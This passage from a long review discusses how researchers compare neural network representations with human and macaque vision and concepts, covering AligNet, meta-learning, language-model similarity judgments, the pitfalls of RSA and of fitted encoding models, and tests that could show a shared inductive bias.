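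Demircan and colleagues also varied the tasks. In one version, they replaced the concept features with CLIP's raw activity from the same layer, in which each number mixes several concepts. In another, they used features from an earlier layer, which mostly represent textures, repeating patterns and parts of objects. Both changes reduced the behavioural gains in nearly every comparison, so the researchers conclude that the gains depend on tasks being both high-level and disentangled (each about a separate concept). However, the number of training tasks also fell, from 7,251 to 768 in the first version and 499 in the second, which could explain some of the difference.

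The brain data, from three people, gave a different result. Meta-learning improved predictions in higher visual areas, but the type of task made no systematic difference. The meta-learned models predicted better than the multitask model, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from learning to learn. But a linear projection cannot give a linear encoding model new information. Here too, it can only make some features more prominent, which helps because ridge regression penalises the large weights needed to amplify weak ones.

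The training used no human similarity judgments, but its tasks came from CLIP, which learned from captions written by people. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks inherit CLIP's biases. Some of the gains for DINOv3 and the masked autoencoder may therefore reflect concepts learned from CLIP. But CLIP's own features also improved, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

### Fitting human judgments directly

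Researchers can also train a network to reproduce human judgments. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this in two stages because the human choices in the THINGS dataset cover only one image of each kind of object.

The first step was to make a teacher from SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, by fitting a linear transformation of its features to human odd-one-out choices. A penalty helped to preserve the existing similarities between closely related images. The fitting used estimates of how likely people were to choose each option, rather than treating each choice as certain, so that the teacher would be less confident where people disagree. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

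The teacher then judged ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs. To ensure that many triplets contained related images, the researchers sorted the photographs into 500 clusters and drew two images from one cluster and one from another. Suppose the teacher gives a 70% probability that a dog and a wolf are the closest pair, 20% for the dog and a lizard, and 10% for the wolf and the lizard. The student networks learned to reproduce all three probabilities by minimising, in simplified form,

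$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for pair $k$. The second term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their pretrained values $\theta_0$. The researchers call the triplets and their labels AligNet.

The student networks were tested against new judgments, collected for the purpose from 473 people, about three types of triplet. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks' choices matched the majority's.

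| Images in the triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

Networks can score above the human figure because they only have to predict the most common answer, which individuals do not always give. The largest gains were for triplets from three different categories, which fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that standard training neglects broad distinctions. Before AligNet, one vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them closer to other animals. The networks also became less certain about the triplets that people took longer to judge.

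These gains show that existing architectures can represent human-like similarities and extend them to new images. A linear transformation improved the teacher, which suggests that SigLIP already encoded much of the necessary information. But the experiment does not explain how people come to organise concepts this way, because that organisation was built into the training. The experiments with broad labels and meta-learning are more informative on this question, although most versions of them also introduced human knowledge indirectly.

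### Learning from few examples and handling unfamiliar images

If human-like similarities are a useful inductive bias, they should help a network learn new categories from a few examples. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested this by giving networks one labelled image per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. In the best example they describe, DINOv2's accuracy at identifying pets rose 2.7-fold.

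AligNet also helped when the training and test images showed different subtypes of a category, as when a network trained on some dog breeds has to recognise others. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of these gains may come from SigLIP instead of human judgments, since SigLIP had learned from far more images than some of the students.

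In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 computer vision models and found that those with representations either very similar or very dissimilar to people's learned better from a few examples than those in between. The most human-like models also performed better on difficult natural images and when the type of image changed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

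Matching one kind of human judgment also doesn't guarantee more human-like learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, used 86 networks to predict people's choices in the same sorting and reward tasks as the later meta-learning study. They included networks that other researchers had modified in three ways to make them more human-like:

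- Harmonization trains networks to rely on the parts of an image that people use.
- DreamSim fits human similarity judgments of synthetic images.
- gLocal fits odd-one-out choices while preserving the similarities between closely related images.

Neither Harmonization nor gLocal consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. Harmonization and gLocal improved the networks' accuracy in the tasks on average, so a modification can make a network a better learner without making it learn more like a person. DreamSim may help with other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites research by Sundaram and colleagues in which it improved object counting, image retrieval and segmentation (outlining the things in an image).

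The training objective also mattered for human-like learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues compared networks trained on the same 15 million captioned images. Networks trained to match images with captions predicted people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR, and networks trained with both objectives did best. Captions contain information that the images don't, so this comparison does not completely separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Across all the vision networks, larger ones predicted choices better, unlike in the odd-one-out comparison.

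Human-like similarities may also make networks easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that networks that agreed more with people's broad similarity judgments tended to have more interpretable features. It found no reliable relationship between interpretability and relying on the same parts of an image as people, but the reported statistics imply that this result rests on only about six networks.

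### Concept similarity in language models

Researchers can also use similarity judgments to study concepts in language models that receive only words. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open-weight models on 128 concepts from THINGS, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two concepts was more similar to a third.

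They used the answers to place the concepts in a 30-dimensional space, with similar concepts close together. They then shifted, rotated and scaled this space to fit one based on human choices as closely as possible. The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining squared distance}}{\text{total squared variation in the human space}}$$

so a model whose concepts had exactly the human arrangement would score 1.

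Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. It was associated with a score about 0.13 higher when the other measured properties were held constant. Wider internal layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted higher scores. Larger models scored higher on average, but the number of weights had no clear effect once the analysis included the other properties. Results were similar for a separate set of 213 emotion words.

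Considered alone, training on images as well as text made no difference to scores, and after these adjustments it predicted slightly lower ones. This seems to conflict with the benefit of captions for image networks, but the study included few models trained on both images and text. Learning from captions may also help a vision network group images by meaning, whereas a language model already learns about meaning from text.

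Studdiford and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, since models with instruction tuning also differ in other ways. Because the models are tested by answering questions, instruction tuning could also raise scores by improving how they answer instead of changing their concepts. If two models represented concepts identically, but the second misunderstood 30% of the questions and answered them at random, the second model's reconstructed space would be noisier and its score would probably be lower. Scores did correlate with performance on a test of following instructions (0.68), which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

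A few model families could be compared more directly because their developers released versions from different stages of training. Scores tended to rise after training on example answers and again after training on preferences between answers, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had less effect. These gains make it more likely that the training itself raises the scores, but it could be improving both the models' concepts and their ability to answer questions.

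General ability did not guarantee a high score either. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open-weight models that did much worse on a standard reasoning benchmark. FastText, an older and far smaller system that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, scored notably well. The researchers used these numbers directly instead of asking it questions, so its score did not depend on understanding instructions. Applying a similar method to the language models' internal activity would help show how much instruction tuning changes their concepts, but the researchers note that there is no agreed way to choose which part of each model to compare.

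## Whether a high similarity score shows a shared inductive bias

Suppose a network trained on captions matches human similarity judgments better than one trained on category labels, and a researcher concludes that language also shapes how people learn to see. The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The score is high because the network and people represent the images in similar ways.
2. A particular bias of the network, here its training objective, caused the similarity.
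3. People have a corresponding bias.

A network can score high on similarity to people without sharing their inductive bias. The score could come from an accident of the test images. The network's representations could resemble human ones because nearly every trained network's do. Or training on captions could have produced the similarity in the network, while people arrived at the same representations by another route.

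### Shortcuts in the test images

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that good predictions do not imply a shared mechanism. Its example, borrowed from Guest and Martin, is a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways.

Simulations by Marin Dujmović and others showed that a network's score on representational similarity analysis (RSA) can depend on an artificial cue in its training images. The researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that gave away the object's category, and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then compared the network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, and found that they could raise or lower the RSA score by changing where the patches went. If the monkeys'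 neurons responded similarly to two categories, placing the patches for those categories close together made the network's representations of them similar too. With the most favourable placement, the network scored as high as one that had been pretrained on ImageNet and had learned from the photographs without patches.

The researchers used the monkey data to decide where to put the patches, so the simulations show that a shortcut can produce a high score but not that this often happens. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, looked for a similar problem in recordings that the Brain-Score benchmark uses. The recordings came from macaques that saw 3,200 images of objects on randomly chosen backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers fitted encoding models for four networks and tested them on 168 pairs of images. The network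 received either the same image as the monkey or the same object from the same angle on a different background. The variance that the networks explained fell by more than half when the background changed.

Since the backgrounds were random, changing them should not have caused a drop if the neurons had ignored them. The drop therefore suggests that the monkeys' neurons also responded to the backgrounds, and that the networks shared some of this sensitivity. Brain-Score is supposed to measure similarity in object recognition, so a researcher who used the score to argue that networks and monkeys recognise objects in the same way would be relying partly on their shared sensitivity to backgrounds.

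Different tests of the same brain area can also disagree. Bowers and colleagues note that one version of MobileNet ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, respond to such conflicting results by comparing decisions instead of whole representations. For each image, they decode a decision from each system, then measure how strongly the systems' decisions correlate. This removes differences that don't matter for the task, although two systems could still agree because both rely on the same shortcut.

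### Fitting can hide the right answer

Even with good images, fitting a network's features to human data can hide the differences between networks. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold two networks' features for the same images, and suppose that $X_2 = X_1A$ for some invertible matrix $A$. For any weights $W$ that a researcher fits to the first network,

$$X_1W = X_2(A^{-1}W)$$

so the second network can produce exactly the same fitted features. The two might group the images very differently before fitting. Afterwards, only the penalty on the weights can separate them.

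Real networks are not related this neatly, so it takes an experiment to find out how serious the problem is. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran one in which they knew the correct answer. They fitted each of 20 image networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They then used one fitted network in place of the human population to generate artificial choices, with as much disagreement as there is between real people. They fitted all 20 original networks to these choices from scratch and tested them on new images. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

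They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data, using each network in turn as the source. The method identified the source less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method does extract information, but few experiments collect close to 4.2 million choices.

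The errors favored a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50, which ranked first too often whichever network had generated the data. Networks were especially hard to identify when the fitting had changed them a lot. Giving every network the same number of features did not reduce the errors. Less flexible fitting did, but it made the predictions of real human choices much worse.

Confusing two similar networks may not matter for studying inductive biases, as long as the top-scoring network has the right type of training or architecture. In Avitan and Golan's larger set of 30 networks, the top-scoring network had the same type of training objective as the source in 73.7% of cases and the same type of architecture in 70.3%, with only convolutional networks and vision transformers to choose between. A small lead after fitting is therefore weak evidence about either. In Muttenthaler and colleagues'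 comparison, the top networks scored far too close together after fitting to identify the best training objective.

These simulations cover only odd-one-out choices, and the problem could be better or worse with brain recordings. The true source was also always among the candidates, which made the test easier than a real experiment, where the source is a human being and none of the candidates is correct.

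### Easy features take up most of the variance

Comparing networks without fitting avoids this problem but runs into another. RSA depends on distances between patterns of activity, and the average squared distance between the patterns for two randomly chosen images is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = 2\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the activity of unit $k$. A feature that accounts for half of the variance therefore accounts for half of the average squared distance, however much or little it matters to what the network does.

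*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard question was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks answered both perfectly, even for new lists. In the last layer before the output, the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance, and the answer to the hard question for only about 5%. RSA would therefore give the easy question about ten times as much weight, although the network needed both answers equally.

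Networks that had learned both tasks therefore looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar to each other, and in some comparisons they looked more like networks that solved easier tasks with the same inputs than like each other.

This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the variance. Training the hard task first narrowed the gap. Features that are common in the training data also take up more of the variance. In addition, networks can represent the same hard feature in several quite different ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, one network might have a unit for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first",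 while a different network has units for "at least one" and "both". The two networks give the same answers but place the input combinations at different distances from one another.

This also affects the noise ceiling. If people represent a difficult distinction in several incompatible ways, their agreement will be low, and a model that has only the easy features may reach the ceiling. The model would then look complete even though it couldn't make a distinction that everyone in the experiment could make.

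A high RSA score may show only that two systems share the features that are easiest to learn. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the survey of 224 models mentioned earlier found so little difference between architectures. They don't conclude that RSA is useless. The shared easy features are real and affect what each network does, and it is unknown whether brains have the same imbalance.

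### Dimensions that most networks share

If most networks learn the same features, a match between one of them and the brain is weak evidence about that network's particular biases. Chen and Bonner tested this possibility on more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity, each a principal component of one layer. They measured each dimension's universality, which is how well the activity of other networks could predict it, and then how well the brain activity of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset could predict it.

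Most dimensions were neither universal nor brain-like. The brain-like ones tended to be shared by other networks. The correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.65 across 19 networks with different architectures and 0.68 across nine ResNet-50s with different training tasks. Hardly any dimensions were brain-like but specific to a few networks, and such dimensions would be the best evidence that a particular architecture or task matters.

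Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions. The RSA scores of the trained networks stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is partly to be expected from the argument about variance, because universal dimensions tend to have high variance. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32, so variance explains a good deal of the relationship but not all of it.

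Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these mostly captured features such as broad brightness gradients and matched the brain much less well. The brain-like dimensions therefore depend on learning. Chen and Bonner add that networks still differ in how well they match the brain and that researchers should keep looking for better designs. Whether a dimension counts as universal also depends on which networks are compared. If someone trained 20 networks to count red pixels, the number of red pixels would be a universal dimension among them.

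Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, asked what makes some networks' dimensions more universal than others'. They gave 162 networks 22,248 photographs from THINGS, calculated how similar each network found every pair, and broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions. A dimension consists of one number per photograph, which is never negative and might be high for animals and near zero for everything else. To compare two networks, they paired up their dimensions one to one so that the overall match was as good as possible. Before a correction for chance, the universality of dimension $k$ in network $m$ is

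$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} \cos^2\left(w_{m,k},\; w_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of networks, $w_{m,k}$ is the dimension's list of numbers, and $\pi(k)$ is its partner in network $m'$. A dimension that every other network reproduced exactly would score 1. The highest actual score was 0.54, so the networks' agreement was far from complete.

People who rated a sample of the dimensions found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly concerned kinds of object. Networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted macaque IT activity (correlation 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76).

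A network's universality had almost no relation to its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of weights (0.08). Mahner and colleagues then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The table gives the estimated share of variation in universality that each difference explains.

| What differed | Networks | Variation explained | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
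| Architecture | 64 | 7% | No |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 | 38% | No |
| Visual task (Taskonomy) | 23 | 60% | Yes |

The last row covers ResNet-50s from Taskonomy, a project that trained the same architecture on the same images for many tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least.

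Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single inductive bias accounts for universality. That seems right for architecture and size, although the confidence interval for architecture reaches 29%. It is less convincing for the training objective. A comparison of nine networks can easily miss a large effect, and the objective had a large, clear effect when the tasks varied widely. Most of the other networks had learned tasks that people find useful, as the researchers acknowledge, so the collection may include too few unusual objectives to show how much the objective matters.

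A feature that nearly all networks learn is weak evidence for any particular bias. Suppose that 95% of convolutional networks develop some dimension and 90% of other networks do too. Finding that dimension in a human brain multiplies the odds that people have something like convolution by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The dimension might come from the structure of the visual world, or from something that all the networks have in common, such as a preference for simplicity. Comparing the networks with each other can't distinguish these explanations, because they all have the shared property.

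Experiments can, however, test whether a particular bias caused the similarity. When Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels, the match with human similarity judgments changed considerably. An experiment like this can identify a cause in the network, but it doesn't show whether people have anything like it.

### Language models and the macaque visual cortex

CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, predicts activity in the human visual cortex very well. So do language models that have never processed an image, when they are given written descriptions of the photographs people saw. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference in monkeys, which have no language. If the predictions succeed because language has reshaped the human visual system, they should fail in monkeys.

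The study used 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, with fMRI recordings from four people and electrode recordings from six macaques. The language models received five captions for each photograph, and the researchers averaged the resulting features. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activity for each type of model.

| Brain area | Vision only | Language only | Vision and language |
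|---|---|---|---|
| Human, higher visual areas | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque, IT | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human, early visual areas | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque, V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The language models predicted activity in macaque IT about as well as in the corresponding human areas. They did much worse in early visual areas in both species, so they could not predict activity in just any brain area. Models that predicted human activity better also tended to predict macaque activity better (rank correlation 0.64).

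The language models learned from text, and macaques do not. Even if the representations are similar and learning from text produced them in the model, the macaques cannot share a bias that comes from text. Conwell and colleagues attribute the similarity to language reflecting the structure of the visible world, which lets a learner pick up much of the same structure from either words or images. Their captions may also have contributed more directly, because people wrote them while looking at the photographs and had already used their own vision to pick out what was worth mentioning.

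The macaque data don't rule out an influence of language on human vision. Conwell and colleagues found that 67% of the variance they could explain in the human areas was shared with macaque IT and at least one of the two best models. The vision model alone accounted for another 18.4% and the language model alone for 14.6%. They stress that the last two figures are similar, which gives no reason to single out language as the source of the difference between the species. An earlier version of the analysis, *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?* (Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024), found that vision models predicted what the macaque data left unexplained about twice as well as language models did (0.187 and 0.095). Still, the language model's share was larger in some areas, including one that responds to bodies. Some of that share could reflect an effect of language, but it could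 also reflect differences between fMRI and electrodes, or between the lives of people and laboratory monkeys.

### Different biases can lead to the same concept

One could reply that two biases correspond if they favour the same generalisations, whatever their sources. A monkey might prefer to group animals together, as captions lead CLIP to do, even though the monkey's preference comes from evolution or from watching things move. On this reading, the macaque result shows only that the researcher described the bias too narrowly.

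But similar representations are poor evidence even of similar preferences, because enough experience can override a soft bias. In the earlier calculation, each named pair of same-shape toys multiplies the odds of shape over colour by about 5.4. After eight pairs, a child who began with no preference favours shape by about 770,000 to one, and a child who began by thinking colour 100 times more likely favours shape by about 7,700 to one. Both would now extend every new name by shape, so comparing their concepts would not distinguish them. After only one pair, the first child would favour shape by about five to one, while the second would still favour colour by about 18 to one.

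Nearly all the similarity scores in the previous two sections compare adults with fully trained networks, so they measure what learners end up with after extensive experience. An inductive bias has its clearest effect when evidence is scarce or ambiguous, as in Gokce and colleagues' comparison of architectures.

### Bowers and his critics

Besides raising the problem of confounds, Bowers and colleagues distinguish two kinds of experiment. One measures how well a network predicts responses to a varied set of images, and the other changes one thing about the images to test a hypothesis. Because a prediction score averages over every kind of variation, even a perfect score would not reveal whether the network used shape or texture, and a poor one would not reveal what to fix. They argue that networks that do well in prediction experiments explain almost none of the findings psychologists have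 obtained by testing hypotheses in the second way.

They want researchers to use what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which would probably expose a claim as false if it were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, describes an example in which people and networks learned to classify objects by how their parts were arranged. Their classifications seemed to agree until the experimenters kept the parts but swapped their positions. People then stopped treating the object as a member of the category, while the networks continued to classify it as one.

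Bowers and colleagues published their article with replies from other researchers. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that the article offers no better alternative. They argue that a scientific model of vision must be able to process images and that the field needs a common set of tests. They plan to add more comparisons to that set. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena at once without ignoring the individual ones.

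In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a response to their critics, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny wanting to abandon neural networks, a position several critics had attributed to them. They reject the demand that every model process photographs. JIM, a model from 1992, can recognise only simple line drawings, but it explains why people are sensitive to the arrangement of an object's parts. Bowers and colleagues also accept that neural networks have had some successes. Networks trained on ImageNet were sensitive to many of the properties that Biederman thought important for recognising objects, and they were surprised to get the same result when they repeated the work.

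Two of the critics, Bradley Love and Robert Mok, cite an experiment that goes beyond correlation. Researchers replaced the activity in one layer of a network with activity translated from a person's brain, and the rest of the network could still name the object more often than chance. Bowers and colleagues reply that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one test and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They also argue that a fitted translation could turn the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture, because shape and texture are correlated in photographs. This objection seems fair, and images in which shape and texture conflict would be a good way to test it.

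The critique is strongest when a single score is used as evidence of how a system works. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers gives a newer example from outside vision. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and his colleagues changed the materials in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, whereas people can recall about seven. The editor who rejected their paper replied that nobody should expect the model to work in extreme situations. That would be a reasonable defence of a tool for making predictions, but not of a theory of memory.

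The claim that networks explain almost nothing in psychology looks less secure than it did in 2022. Lu and colleagues' developmental diet, for example, brought networks closer to people in two tests of shape. A controlled experiment on images can show that a network and a person both rely on shape, but not why they do, because that depends on how they learned.

### Tests that would support the inference

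To show that a bias, such as the training objective, caused the similarity, researchers need to train networks that differ only in that bias. They should repeat the training with several random starting weights, and with more than one architecture and image collection, because an objective that matters a lot for a transformer may hardly matter for a convolutional network. If changing the objective affects the match with people in the same way in all these settings, the objective is very likely the cause.

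The choice of test images matters as much. If two networks give the same answer to 95% of randomly chosen triplets, only about 50 triplets in an experiment of 1,000 can help decide between them. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the candidates disagree. Researchers could also simulate the experiment beforehand, with realistic noise, to check that it would identify the right network if that network were among the candidates. Using images unlike those used for fitting, and removing backgrounds and other cues that the candidates might share with people by accident, would make the test harder.

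Neither step shows that a person or an animal has the bias. To show that, a researcher has to give the learner and the network the same experience and change it for both. Chicks fail to recognise an object from new angles if they have only seen it move too fast. A network whose objective depends on the order of frames should fail in the same way when its video is sped up, while one that learns from each frame separately should not. If only the first network failed as the chicks do, that would be much better evidence that chicks also learn from gradual change than a high similarity score would be. The line-drawing experiments come close to this design, since transformers failed along with the chicks while convolutional networks succeeded.

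Researchers can't control everything a child sees, but the toddlers who learned names for same-shape toys show that a few minutes of teaching a week can be enough to change how children extend new names. Researchers could give networks video and speech from the same sessions and test them on new objects after each one, while the evidence is still limited. The toddlers needed to hear the names, so a network that learned to extend new names by shape from the toys alone would have a different bias, even if its similarity judgments closely matched theirs.
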